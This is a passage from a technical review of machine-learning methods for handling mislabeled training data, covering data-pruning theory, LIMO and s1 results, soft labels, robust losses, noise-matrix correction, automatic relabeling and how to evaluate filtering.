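A labeler with 10% error is at an angle of 18° to the truth, so ρ, the cosine of that angle, is 0.95. Another cosine, ρ_g, measures how closely the selector and the labeler align. The amount of data is represented by φ = d/n, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of samples, which is close to zero when data are plentiful.

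The "keep hard" rule keeps samples whose distance from the selector's boundary, |x · w_o|, is below a threshold, and the "keep easy" rule keeps those above one. Neither rule uses the recorded label. A stricter version also drops every sample whose recorded label differs from the selector's prediction. The final model is a linear classifier that minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the recorded labels.

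The labeler's mistakes all fall between its own boundary and the true one, so they are input-dependent. At distance t from the true boundary, measured in standard deviations of the input, a label is wrong with probability e(t) = Φ(−t/tan θ), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Two models that are as accurate as the labeler and err independently disagree there with probability 2e(t)(1 − e(t)). With 10% error, this gives:

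| Distance from the true boundary | Label is wrong | Two such models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

About 42% of the labels are wrong in the tenth of samples closest to the boundary, compared with 0.3% in the farthest half.

Theorem 2 of the paper covers the case where samples vastly outnumber dimensions and the selector's weights point at least partly in the labeler's direction (ρ_g > 0). It compares all rules that keep the same share of samples and depend only on distance from the selector's boundary:

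- **Part A:** If the labeler and the selector are both nearly perfect, "keep hard" gives the lowest error.
- **Part B:** If the labeler is poor but the selector is nearly perfect, "keep easy" gives the lowest error.

With a perfect selector and a labeler with 10% error, the paper's formulas give a final error of 10% after training on all the data, 8.5% after training on the hardest half, and 0.7% after training on the easiest half.

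The formulas also show why. The final boundary moves toward the selector's if only very easy samples remain, and ends up at the labeler's if only a thin band of hard samples remains. In effect, keeping easy samples means relying on the selector, while keeping hard ones means relying on the labels.

Assuming a perfect selector makes little sense when some labels are wrong, because the developer could replace the recorded labels with the selector's predictions. Real selectors learn from the same labelers and are often no more accurate than they are. If the selector and the labeler each have 10% error and their mistakes are independent, the best "keep easy" threshold lowers the final error only to about 7%. If the selector has learned exactly the labeler's mistakes, no rule of this kind helps, and the error stays at 10%.

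### Four combinations of data and labels

Theorem 2 compares different ways of keeping a fixed share of samples, so it does not determine whether to remove any. To study that question, Dohmatob and colleagues simulated four cases, combining few or many samples with a perfect or poor labeler. In each case, they compared "keep hard" with random selection for every possible share.

Training on all the data gave the lowest error in three of the four cases. Heavy pruning was best only when data were plentiful and the labels accurate. With few samples, the model needed all of them, and with a poor labeler, the hardest samples had the worst labels. The simulations did not include "keep easy", so they don't contradict the finding that easy samples are the better choice when data are scarce.

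The paper's settings for "keep hard" are inconsistent when the labeler is perfect. A perfect labeler has the same weights as the truth, up to scale, so the selector must be at the same angle to both. But the paper lists a cosine of 1 for one angle and 0.5 for the other, so it is unclear how good the selector was in the one case that favored pruning.

### Tests on ImageNet

Dohmatob and colleagues then trained an image network on part of ImageNet and used it to label and select images for training a new network. "Keep easy" worked better when the first network had trained on 160,000 images. When it had trained on 1.2 million, "keep hard" worked better, and the new network performed almost as well as one trained on the true labels.

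This result fits the theory, but the larger training set both improved the labels and provided more data, so either change could have caused the switch. The same network also both selected and labeled the samples, whereas Part B of the theorem requires a selector that is much better than the labeler.

In another test, they repeatedly retrained a network on its own predicted labels. Accuracy fell each round when the new network trained on all the images, but held up when it trained only on hard images with valid labels. Part of that benefit presumably came from checking that the labels were valid, which is hard to do without a better source of labels.

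### What LIMO and s1 add

The paper also uses its theory to explain two results from language models that solve mathematics problems. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, started with tens of millions of problems. They removed those that a fairly small model could solve in a few attempts, then those that much stronger models solved too often, and balanced the rest across topics, which left 817 problems. A model trained on these solved 57.1% of problems from AIME, a difficult high-school competition, and 94.8% from MATH, an easier collection. Earlier models trained on about 100 times as many examples had reached 6.5% and 59.2%.

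*s1* (2025) describes a similar selection of 1,000 problems from 59,000. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU hours, compared with 7 for the selected problems. Choosing 1,000 problems at random, or evenly across topics without regard to difficulty, gave much worse results. *s1* concludes that quality, difficulty and diversity are all needed.

Dohmatob and colleagues compare these results with another group's scores on only the hardest AIME questions. The table gives the percentage of questions solved. Its two halves come from different papers and use different scoring methods.

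| Training examples | All AIME 2024 questions | Hardest AIME questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 56.7 | 28.4 |
| 2,000 | – | 35.4 |
| 10,000 | – | 52.1 |
| 59,000 | 53.3 | – |
| 114,000 | 50.2 | 47.9 |
| 1 million | – | 64.9 |

One interpretation is that the untrained model already labels most questions well, so a few hard examples are enough to refine it, but it labels the hardest questions poorly and needs far more data for them.

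The comparison with the theory is loose because the theory's labeler produces the training labels, whereas in *s1* a stronger model, Gemini, wrote the solutions. The untrained model's ability therefore does not measure the quality of the labels. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the gap between 56.7% and 53.3% is a single question. This makes the results much stronger evidence that 1,000 examples can match 59,000 than that they can beat them.

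Ye and colleagues argue for a simpler explanation, that the model had already learned the mathematics from its general training text and needed only a few good demonstrations of how to use it. Sorscher and colleagues similarly found that a network first trained on a large image collection did as well after further training on a selected 10% of CIFAR-10 as on all of it. A small dataset may therefore count as plentiful for a model with this much prior training.

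Neither LIMO nor *s1* directly tested disputed samples. A problem that every model fails is hard, but the models may all give the same answer, and the official answer could be wrong.

### Training on almost nothing but the hardest samples

*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) shows how far pruning can go under ideal conditions. The classifier is again linear and fitted with squared loss, with perfect labels, a perfect selector, and many more samples P than input dimensions N. The best rule then keeps only about 2N samples, however large P is, and gives an error of about 0.23N/P. Training on all the data gives an error that falls only as 1/√P.

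For 100 dimensions and 10,000 samples, the paper's formulas give these errors:

| Samples used for training | Error |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 200 at random | 21% |
| The 200 closest to the boundary | 0.27% |
| 200 in the best thin band near the boundary | 0.23% |

The best band is close to the boundary but does not touch it. Squared loss pushes the output for every sample toward exactly +1 or −1. A linear classifier can produce such outputs only if the samples are all about equally far from the boundary, and the relative differences in distance are largest at the boundary. Dohmatob points out that the pure "keep hard" rule is therefore not quite optimal, contrary to the earlier papers, although its error is only about 15% higher.

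Much of the gain over training on all the data comes from avoiding a weakness of squared loss. In the model that Sorscher and colleagues studied, which uses a different training rule, error falls in proportion to 1/P even without pruning. A developer who uses another loss should not expect a tenfold improvement.

When dimensions far outnumber samples, the best rule keeps the easiest samples, about 54% of the total if the selector is perfect. The benefit is small. With 100 dimensions per sample, the error falls from about 47.5% to 47.1%. In a simulation where the selector was 36° from the true direction, and so had 20% error, keeping every sample worked best.

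Dohmatob derives the general formulas with the replica method, a technique from physics that is not fully rigorous. For squared loss, these formulas match those Dohmatob and colleagues had obtained by other means. The results cover only linear models, and Dohmatob names neural networks as the next step.

### When the selector learns from the labels it judges

All these proofs take the selector from outside the dataset, but a developer usually has to train it on the same data. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (Cui and Lu, 2026) analyzes the case where one linear model trains on a dataset and its predictions then determine how a second model uses that dataset.

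In one example, the inputs form two overlapping clouds, one for each class, and 20% of the labels are flipped at random. A first model trains on all the samples, and a second trains only on those the first classified correctly. The second model is more accurate.

This result differs from Theorem 2 in almost every assumption. The flips are random, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues' labeler makes mistakes near the boundary. The rule uses the recorded labels, and the selector was trained on the flipped labels. The number of samples is also comparable to the number of dimensions.

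The rule also removes many correctly labelled samples. The clouds overlap so much that even the best possible classifier gets the true class wrong for 21% of samples. If the first model were that good, it would contradict about 33% of the recorded labels, and only 48% of those labels would be flipped. Removing these samples would still reduce the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 6%.

The gain from dropping misclassified samples probably comes from reducing overfitting, which a developer can also do with stronger regularization, a penalty on large weights. Cui and Lu held the penalty fixed and note that nobody has worked out whether such gains remain when it is set to its best value. The gain therefore doesn't show that dropping misclassified samples generally improves a model. Even with unlimited data, the second model could learn little beyond what the first had learned, as with the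 single-classifier filter for Google Play apps.

Their analysis also weakens the advice to keep easy samples when data are scarce. They consider a developer who can label only some of the inputs, trains a first model on part of those labels, and uses it as a selector to choose which other inputs to label. When there were as many inputs as dimensions, choosing easy inputs worked better than choosing hard ones if the selector was perfect, but consistently worse if the selector was trained on the few available labels, because the easy samples pulled the final model toward the selector's mistakes. In another case, with more data, a mixture of inputs close to the boundary and far from it worked better than either kind alone.

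### Where distance and disagreement differ

In these linear models, distance from the boundary is a good substitute for disagreement. As the earlier table shows, two models with 10% error and independent mistakes disagree on half of the inputs at the boundary and on almost none one standard deviation away. Query by committee, which requests labels for inputs on which a committee of models disagree, uses the same connection.

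The substitution fails in several situations:

- **Shared mistakes.** Models that learned the same wrong boundary agree about most inputs near the true one. Their disputed samples are close to their own boundary, which may be in the wrong place.
- **Rare samples.** Models can disagree about these even if the class is perfectly clear. The linear proofs and examples above leave out this case, because their inputs form one or two large clouds with no small, separate groups. They therefore give no reason to reject the long-tail argument for keeping rare samples.
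- **Limited models.** In the earlier example with two features and four linear classifiers, every sample is disputed because no linear boundary can separate the classes.
- **Wrong labels far from the boundary.** Whether such a sample counts as hard depends on the definition.

Dohmatob and colleagues measure a sample's distance from the decision boundary without using its label, so they count a typical harmless mole mislabeled "melanoma" as easy. The margin that Sorscher and colleagues use includes the label, so the same mole has a large negative margin and counts as one of the hardest samples. The two definitions mostly agree when labels are correct, but when labels are wrong, "keep the hardest" can mean keeping either the samples on which the models disagree or those whose labels contradict every model's prediction.

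Difficulty scores for neural networks usually depend on the label. EL2N, one of the most common, is the distance between a network's predicted probabilities and the recorded label early in training, averaged over several networks. On ImageNet, Sorscher and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.7 among EL2N, memorization scores, and how many of ten varied models misclassify an image. These scores thus partly measure votes against the label, the same evidence that majority and consensus filters use to remove samples. Other difficulty scores ranked the images quite differently.

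### Why a sample's value depends on the others

All these rules rank samples once and then remove many of them together. Suppose a dataset contains ten nearly identical photographs of an unusual melanoma. If any single photograph is left out of training, the model still classifies it correctly because it has learned from the other nine, so each looks redundant. Removing nine does little harm, but removing all ten leaves the model with no example of this kind of melanoma.

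In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) ranked the samples in an artificial dataset, MNIST and CIFAR-10 by EL2N and by how often a network forgot them (classified them correctly and later got them wrong). They then removed samples in steps, easiest first, and retrained at each step until almost none were left.

Removing about 40% of the artificial data, 90% of MNIST and 40% of CIFAR-10 by score barely reduced accuracy. But removing the same number at random was only about two percentage points worse on CIFAR-10, and less than that on the other two. When very few samples remained, random selection was better than either score, and keeping the samples scored as least important worked better than keeping those scored as most important. Freese and Theunissen conclude that a sample's score depends on which other samples are present, and that a very small training set needs a mixture of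 easy and hard samples.

*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) similarly argues against pruning by score when 30% or less of the data is kept. Both papers conflict with the hope that networks can perform well when trained on a tiny set of hard samples, as linear models do in Dohmatob's proof. The proof assumes a perfect selector, and its inputs have no separate groups that pruning could remove entirely.

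Freese and Theunissen repeated the experiment with 30% of the training labels replaced at random. Removing the easiest samples first hurt accuracy badly, because both scores ranked mislabeled samples among the hardest, so these made up a growing share of what remained. Removing the hardest samples first raised accuracy at the start. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, doing this with EL2N worked about as well as first removing the samples known to be mislabeled.

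This shows that label quality can completely reverse the order in which samples should be removed. Reversing the order is riskier than this result suggests, though, because random errors are easier to find than human ones. Freese and Theunissen acknowledge that their artificial noise may be too favorable. They also computed each ranking only once. Removing samples in small steps and rescoring the rest would probably avoid some of the damage, but they did not test this.

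### Combining data quantity and label quality

The table shows what follows from each combination of data amount and label quality. In the proofs, "plentiful" and "scarce" describe the number of samples relative to the number of input dimensions. No one has found an equivalent ratio for neural networks, so developers have to judge whether data is plentiful by whether accuracy still rises when they add more. Cui and Lu's example with 20% flipped labels falls between the rows because it has similar numbers of samples and dimensions.

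| Data and labels | Proved for linear models | Measured | Extrapolated to disputed samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, accurate | With a perfect selector, about 2N samples near the boundary are enough | "Keep hard" won on ImageNet with 1.2 million images; on smaller image sets, random selection won when very few samples remained | Keep them, and save compute by removing some of the samples on which models agree |
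| Plentiful, often wrong | If the labeler errs near the boundary and the selector is nearly perfect, "keep easy" is best for a given share | With 30% random errors, removing the hardest samples first raised accuracy on image sets | Drop them only if hand checks find that their labels are much worse than the rest |
| Scarce, accurate | With a perfect selector, keeping the easiest 54% helps slightly | In simulations, keeping everything was best with a poor selector | Keep them, since models trained on little data are poor selectors |
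| Scarce, often wrong | No best rule proved | In simulations, keeping everything beat "keep hard"; on ImageNet with 160,000 images, "keep easy" beat "keep hard" | Keep most of them, and remove only samples whose labels nearly every model contradicts |

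## Keeping a sample without trusting its label fully

A developer who keeps a disputed sample must still choose how strongly its recorded label should influence the next model. Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, the loss −log p from the earlier examples, where p is the probability a model gives to the recorded class. The developer can reduce the label's influence without discarding the sample by changing the size of this loss, its shape, or the label itself.

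### Lower weights

The simplest option is to multiply each sample's loss by a weight, so that training minimizes Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ. The weights can come from trust scores. For example, *Unsupervised label noise modeling and loss correction* (Arazo Sánchez, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) models the losses during training as a mixture of two distributions, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones, so a sample's loss indicates how likely its label is to be wrong.

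In the earlier example, ten of 100 similar photographs of harmless moles are mislabeled "melanoma", and the labels' pushes cancel out when the network gives "harmless" a probability of 0.9. If each of the ten wrong labels has a weight of 0.2, the pushes cancel out at 90/(90 + 2), or about 0.98.

Weighting works best if the trust scores separate right from wrong labels among similar samples. Giving every disputed sample the same low weight doesn't help in a region where most labels are wrong, because the wrong labels still outweigh the right ones. Weighting also fails if training continues until the network fits every label. The network memorizes a wrong label more slowly when its weight is low, but the loss keeps falling until the network gives that label a probability near 1.

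### The arithmetic of a soft label

A soft label changes the target instead. Suppose six of ten dermatologists call a photograph a melanoma and four call it a harmless mole. If the network gives melanoma a probability of p, the loss for this 60/40 label is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p). This loss is lowest at p = 0.6, where its slope, −0.6/p + 0.4/(1 − p), is zero. With a hard "melanoma" label, the slope is −1/p, which is never zero, so the loss keeps falling as p rises toward 1.

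The table shows the losses for three predictions. The push is the target minus p, and a positive push raises the probability of melanoma.

| p | Hard label: loss | Hard label: push | 60/40 label: loss | 60/40 label: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | +0.40 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | +0.10 | 0.98 | −0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | +0.01 | 1.85 | −0.39 |

Training on the hard label keeps moving the prediction toward 100%, though ever more weakly, while training on the soft label brings an overconfident prediction back down to 60%. With 100 nearly identical photographs, 60 of them labeled "melanoma", hard labels would also lead to a prediction of 60%, provided the network didn't memorize individual photographs. Soft labels therefore matter most for ambiguous samples with few similar ones, and for networks that can memorize. They do harm when the probabilities are wrong. If the four dissenting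 dermatologists were careless, the 60/40 label would train the network to be less certain than the photograph justifies.

### Training on the full range of human answers

Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on 9,000 CIFAR-10H images at a time, using either the original labels or soft labels, which give the share of people who chose each class.

With the human shares, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10's other 50,000 images, and cross-entropy fell from 0.7 to 0.5. On photographs of less typical objects, such as an ibex labeled as a deer, average accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%, and cross-entropy fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Cross-entropy fell mainly because the networks were much less confident when they were wrong.

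Peterson and colleagues then fine-tuned networks already trained on the 50,000 images, using the CIFAR-10H images with different targets. The table gives the cross-entropy on images the networks had not trained on, averaged over the eight networks, and lower is better. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, and CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of similar photographs.

| Target for fine-tuning | Compared with human answers | Compared with original labels | CIFAR-10.1 |
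|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Mixup | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| One soft label per class | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Each image's human answers | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| One human answer, drawn anew each epoch | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

Models trained on detailed answers for each image predicted human uncertainty best. On CIFAR-10.1, however, one soft label per class did nearly as well, so most of the gain came from knowing which classes people confuse. When scored against the original labels, models trained on soft targets did slightly worse than those trained on hard ones. Few of the original labels in this set are wrong, so the experiment is evidence about ambiguous samples, not label noise.

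Averaging the probabilities of all eight networks before fine-tuning gave a cross-entropy of 0.41 with the human answers. Model votes can therefore partly replace human ones, although the averaged networks had also seen fewer images.

### Modeling each annotator separately

Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* that models have low confidence on disputed texts because developers combine several people's labels into one. They trained models on the majority labels from three collections of social media posts that annotators had rated for offensiveness or hate speech. The more the annotators disagreed about a post, the less confident the model was in its majority label (agreement and confidence correlated at 0.37 to 0.45).

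Anand and colleagues then trained a model called DisCo, which takes a post and an annotator's identity and predicts that annotator's label. For posts where the first model's confidence in the majority label was below 0.5, DisCo was more confident in the minority labels than in the majority ones. They take this as a sign that DisCo learns from information that majority voting throws away.

This result follows partly from how Anand and colleagues selected the posts. Two of the collections have only two classes, so confidence below 0.5 in the majority label means confidence above 0.5 in the minority one. In examples where DisCo's confidence in the minority label was high, they also judged the majority label to be wrong, which fits the older view that low confidence points to labeling errors. Disagreement and low confidence remained linked even when the annotators were separated, with correlations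 of 0.44 to 0.51 for DisCo.

Annotator-aware training suits subjective tasks in which each person labels many samples. DisCo confidently learned both labels for 41% of the posts people disagreed on in a dataset averaging 64 labels per person, and for 34% in one averaging 479. In a third dataset, which had three classes and only 17 labels per person, it learned more than one label for about 12% of such posts. These figures measure confidence on the training data, so they don't show whether the method predicts new posts more accurately.

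### Soft labels from the model's own predictions

Most datasets have only one label per sample. Adelöw, Gamba and Maki (2025), in *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification*, start from that label and gradually replace it with the network's own predictions. After each epoch, the new target is

(γA · old target + latest prediction) / (γA + 1),

where A is the amount of evidence behind the old target and γ, slightly below 1, makes older evidence count less. In their usual settings for image networks, the recorded label initially counts as much as 1,000 predictions and γ is 0.99. It then makes up 85% of the target after 100 epochs and 34% after 300.

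The table gives their best test accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent. Label smoothing moves the same small amount of probability from each sample's recorded class to the other classes.

| Training | Symmetric noise 20% | 50% | 80% | Asymmetric noise 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 86.8 | 81.5 | 63.6 | 80.3 |
| Label smoothing | 87.9 | 81.5 | 64.7 | 82.0 |
| Targets from predictions | 93.4 | 90.7 | 77.5 | 91.7 |

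Label smoothing helped little because it softens right labels as much as wrong ones. When Adelöw and colleagues also trained the network to give consistent predictions for heavily altered copies of an image, accuracy rose to 95.1% even at 80% noise. Without added noise, the basic method hardly changed accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it raised one network's accuracy from 76.6% to 79.1% and reduced the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy from 19.4% to 1.0%.

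All the noise in these tests was artificial. The method's weakness is that a network can reinforce its own mistakes. If it keeps predicting "harmless" for an unusual melanoma, the target for that melanoma will drift toward "harmless" too.

### Losses that limit the pull of one label

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a single label that the model considers very unlikely can have a large loss. The mean absolute error, 1 − p, can't exceed 1. Generalized cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, lies between the two. It approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and equals the mean absolute error at q = 1. The push toward the recorded class is p^q(1 − p), which gives:

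| Probability of the recorded class | Cross-entropy (q → 0) | q = 0.7 | Mean absolute error (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Suppose a network gives a 1% probability of melanoma to a harmless mole that someone mislabeled "melanoma". Cross-entropy pushes the network toward the wrong label about 100 times as hard as mean absolute error does. But a network that has never seen a pink melanoma may also give the first one a 1% probability of melanoma, even though that label is correct. Mean absolute error, which is a bounded loss, then slows learning from this rare sample by the same factor.

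The mean absolute error also has a useful mathematical property. With K classes, its values for all possible labels of a sample always add up to K − 1. If a share η of labels changes at random to one of the other classes, the expected loss is therefore

(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) · (loss for the true label) + η.

A loss is called symmetric if, for any prediction, its sum over all K possible labels is the same constant. Suppose each label has probability η of being wrong, with every wrong class equally likely. If the loss is symmetric and η is below (K − 1)/K, the model with the lowest expected loss on the noisy labels also has the lowest expected loss on the true ones.

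The weak push can prevent a network from learning at all. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) combines the mean absolute error with a linear symmetric loss whose push does not shrink for unlikely labels. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the combination in the last row.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, no added noise | CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | CIFAR-100, no added noise | CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | CIFAR-100, asymmetric 40% |
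|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5 | 69.7 | 77.3 | 47.8 | 45.5 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 93.5 | 74.3 | 61.4 | 56.4 | 40.2 |
| Mean absolute error | 88.8 | 84.3 | 16.7 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| α-MAE | 92.6 | 88.2 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 42.0 |

Robust losses are most attractive when wrong labels are common and scattered at random. On CIFAR-100 without added noise, even the best compromise lowered accuracy by about three points. With 40% asymmetric noise, it was less accurate than cross-entropy. A different learning-rate schedule raised its accuracy from 42.0% to 65.0%, compared with 49.1% for cross-entropy. Comparing losses fairly therefore requires tuning training separately for each one.

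The gains also held for human labeling errors. On CIFAR-100N, which is CIFAR-100 with crowd workers' labels, α-MAE reached 59.4%, compared with 54.3% to 56.4% for five other robust losses.

### Correcting for known error rates

Each entry Tᵢⱼ of a noise matrix T is the probability that people record true class i as class j. During training, the developer uses T to convert the model's probabilities pᵢ for the true classes into a probability for the recorded label y. The loss becomes −log Σᵢ pᵢTᵢᵧ.

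This can correct a mistake that voting can't. In the earlier example, where doctors recorded 30% of melanomas as harmless, a model trained the ordinary way predicts "harmless" for lesions with a 60% chance of being melanoma, because only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of their labels are "melanoma". With the matrix, the model can match those labels while giving melanoma a probability of 60%, so it correctly predicts "melanoma".

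The correction works best when errors come from a stable process with known rates, such as a screening test. With the wrong rates, it creates new errors. If the developer assumed that doctors miss half of all melanomas, the model would learn a probability of 0.42/0.5 = 84%. The correction also fails when errors depend on the input, because a single matrix can't describe both melanomas that doctors nearly always recognize and melanomas that they usually miss.

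### Retraining on plausible versions of the labels

Even if we know the correct rates of label errors, we can't tell which labels are wrong. In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) study how this affects individual patients. They took five clinical datasets, treated the labels as true, and flipped 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive ones. A prediction counts as regretful if it seems right according to the available labels but is actually wrong, or the reverse.

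In a mortality dataset of 20,334 patients with 40% of positive labels flipped, a noise-corrected loss lowered a linear model's true error on the training data from 33.2% to 19.4%. Regret, the share of patients for whom the model's apparent and actual results differ, stayed at 19.5%. With ordinary training, regret equals the share of wrong labels by definition, because the two results differ exactly when the label is wrong, whatever the model predicts. The correction did change the kind of regret, lowering the share of patients for whom the model was wrong but seemed right from 17.3% to 5.8%.

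To find unreliable predictions, Nagaraj and colleagues retrain the model many times:

1. They use the assumed error rates to calculate how likely each recorded label is to be wrong.
2. They flip labels at random with these probabilities, and reject any draw with an unusually high or low share of flips.
3. They train a model on the resulting labels, which are one plausible version of the truth.
4. They repeat this and count how often the models contradict the labels drawn for each sample.

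Suppose half of all patients are ill, and 40% of the ill but none of the healthy are recorded wrongly. Then 20 of every 70 "healthy" records, or 29%, are wrong. Patients A and B both have "healthy" records. If every model predicts "healthy" for A, the models contradict the label drawn for A in 29% of runs. If every model predicts "ill" for B, they contradict the label drawn for B in 71% of runs, so B's record is the one to check first. For networks that can memorize their training labels, these contradictions must again be counted using out-of-fold predictions.

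For a new patient, the developer can count how many of the retrained models disagree with the deployed one and withhold the prediction if many do. Nagaraj and colleagues applied this method to 992 experiments searching for DNA segments that regulate genes. Skipping the 20% of experiments on which the models disagreed most raised the share of successes by 10.7% compared with using the deployed model's own confidence to decide which to skip.

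In the clinical tests, the researchers added the noise themselves, so they knew its rates. A developer who assumes the wrong rates will generate implausible labels, and the models' agreement on them may be misleading.

### Automatic relabeling

Some methods replace suspicious labels with the model's predictions. *LiNC* (Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg, 2026) gives each sample a trust value t, which starts at 1. The training target is t · (recorded label) + (1 − t) · (prediction), and training adjusts t along with the network. Apart from a small constant pull toward zero, t rises when the loss on the recorded label (−log p, where p is the predicted probability of that label) is lower than the entropy of the prediction, and falls when it is higher. If a network gives two classes 70% and 30%, the entropy is 0.61. The loss is 0.36 if the recorded label is the likelier class, so t rises, and 1.20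 if it is the other class, so t falls.

After five epochs, LiNC sorts the samples into three groups by trust value and treats the lowest group as mislabeled. It replaces those samples' labels with the network's predicted probabilities for five more epochs, and then with the network's most likely class. It keeps the labels of the middle group because those samples may be ambiguous. When Moturu and colleagues used only two groups, the method changed too many correct labels.

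On ten sets of medical images with 50% symmetric label noise, average accuracy at the end of training rose from 58.8% to 80.2%. Most of this gain came from preventing the model from memorizing wrong labels late in training. When each method was measured at its best epoch, the average gain over all noise levels was only 1.3 percentage points, so a developer with clean validation data would get most of the benefit from early stopping.

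Relabeling helps most when the model is much more reliable than the labels it replaces. On tissue images with 10% noise, LiNC lowered final accuracy from 95.4% to 91.5%. Moturu and colleagues note that the method always finds three groups, even in a dataset without errors, and that it may confidently change correct labels in rare classes. They did not test it on real labeling errors.

### An extra class for abstaining

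A developer can also add an "abstain" output during training. Let b be the probability that the network does not abstain, and let h = −log(p/b) be the loss for the recorded class after leaving out the abstain output. The total loss is

b · h − c · log b,

where c sets the cost of abstaining. For a given h above c, this is lowest at b = c/h. With c = 1, a label that gets 5% of the remaining probability has h = 3.0, so the network does best by abstaining with a probability of 67%. A label that gets 50% has h = 0.69, and the network should not abstain at all.

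Abstaining reduces that label's influence on training to one third. Abstaining works best when wrong labels share a visible feature, such as the blur of one clinic's camera, because the network can then learn to abstain on new inputs with the same feature. If c is too low, the network abstains on rare and difficult samples before it has learned them. If c is too high, it fits the wrong labels as usual.

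### When to pay for another human label

Another person's label adds new information, while an automatic rule can only use what is already in the dataset. The table uses the earlier example, with 1,000 samples, 10% random noise and three models that are each 80% accurate, to show where this matters most. It gives the expected number of wrong labels if the developer keeps the existing labels, switches them to the other class, or replaces them with labels from a new annotator who is right 95% of the time.

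| Votes | Samples | Wrong if kept | Wrong if changed automatically | Wrong with new human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for the recorded label | 462 | 1 | 461 | 23 |
| 2 for, 1 against | 355 | 10 | 345 | 18 |
| 1 for, 2 against | 125 | 38 | 87 | 6 |
| 3 against | 58 | 51 | 7 | 3 |

When all three models contradict the label, changing it automatically corrects a net 44 labels, and paying for 58 human labels corrects only about four more. When two of the three contradict it, changing it automatically introduces more errors than it fixes, but 125 human labels would correct 32 errors. When most models support the label, replacing it with a single new human label makes the data worse, so the developer should either keep the original or get a second label and ask a third person whenever the two differ.

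The cost of relabeling depends on who can judge the samples. Peterson and colleagues paid online workers $1.50 for 200 images, so 125 labels would cost about 94 cents at that rate. If a specialist charged $5 per scan, the same number of labels would cost $625, or almost $20 per corrected error. That is still cheap if the scans show rare cancers and collecting more of them would take years. Moturu and colleagues suggest sending the least trusted labels to experts but did not test this. None of these studies compares human relabeling with automatic rules at equal cost.

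The calculation assumes that the new annotator's errors are independent of the old ones. But in CIFAR-10N, three people sometimes chose the same wrong label, and a fourth might well have agreed with them. For ambiguous samples, a developer needs several new labels to form a soft label. Peterson and colleagues found that most human uncertainty was concentrated in about 30% of their images, so collecting several labels only for those would save money. Model votes can't reliably identify them, because networks often agree on images that people label differently. If a photograph doesn't show whether a lesion is a melanoma, a biopsy is a better use of the money than more labels.

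## Testing whether discarding helped and whom it hurt

A new label or a biopsy can settle which class a single sample belongs to. To learn whether discarding a group of samples improved the next model, a developer has to train that model in several ways and compare the results.

Take the earlier consensus filter, which removed 332 of 10,000 samples, 256 of them mislabeled. The developer should compare the filtered training set with at least four others:

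| Training set | Question that the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 samples | Did filtering help at all? |
| 9,668 samples, after removing 332 at random | Does it matter which samples the filter removed? |
| 9,668 samples, after removing as many from each class as the filter did, but at random | Did the filter merely change the balance between classes? |
| All 10,000 samples, with lower weights or new labels for the 332 | Is it better to keep these samples with less trust? |

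Removing samples at random would eliminate only about 17 of the 500 wrong labels and leave the noise rate at 5%, compared with 2.5% after filtering. If models trained on the two sets are equally accurate, the cleaner labels made no measurable difference.

Each version needs several training runs with different seeds, because a single run can score well by chance. The developer should also tune the training settings separately for each version and keep the number of training steps equal, since 50 epochs on half the data give a model only half as many updates.

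The test set must also be large enough. If two binary classifiers disagree on 8% of n test samples, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about √(0.08/n), which is 0.9 percentage points for 1,000 samples and 0.5 for 3,200.

Researchers should evaluate all versions on the same test set, without filtering it or using it to choose the removal budget. They should choose the budget on separate validation data, which must also stay the same throughout. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues predicted which apps would leave Google Play, and their filters never improved the predictions. They at first saw a small gain from changing the labels of flagged apps, but it disappeared when they fixed a leak by drawing the validation set only once. Their methods for flagging apps still ran on the whole dataset, including the test apps, so test labels could influence which training apps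 they removed. If this had any effect, it probably favored filtering.

### Matching the removal budget

Two filters are hard to compare if one removes far more samples than the other. *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can make a filter look better than it is. The paper's filter rates each image by how many similar images have a different label, how far it lies from the center of its cluster, and how hard it was to learn. The filter then sorts the images into groups and keeps only the cleanest group. The developer chooses the number of groups, which only indirectly determines how many images the filter removes.

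They tested the filter on CIFAR-10 after corrupting 5% of the 50,000 training images. They randomly changed the labels of most of these and replaced the rest with unusual images. The counts below are approximate and are calculated from the rates they report.

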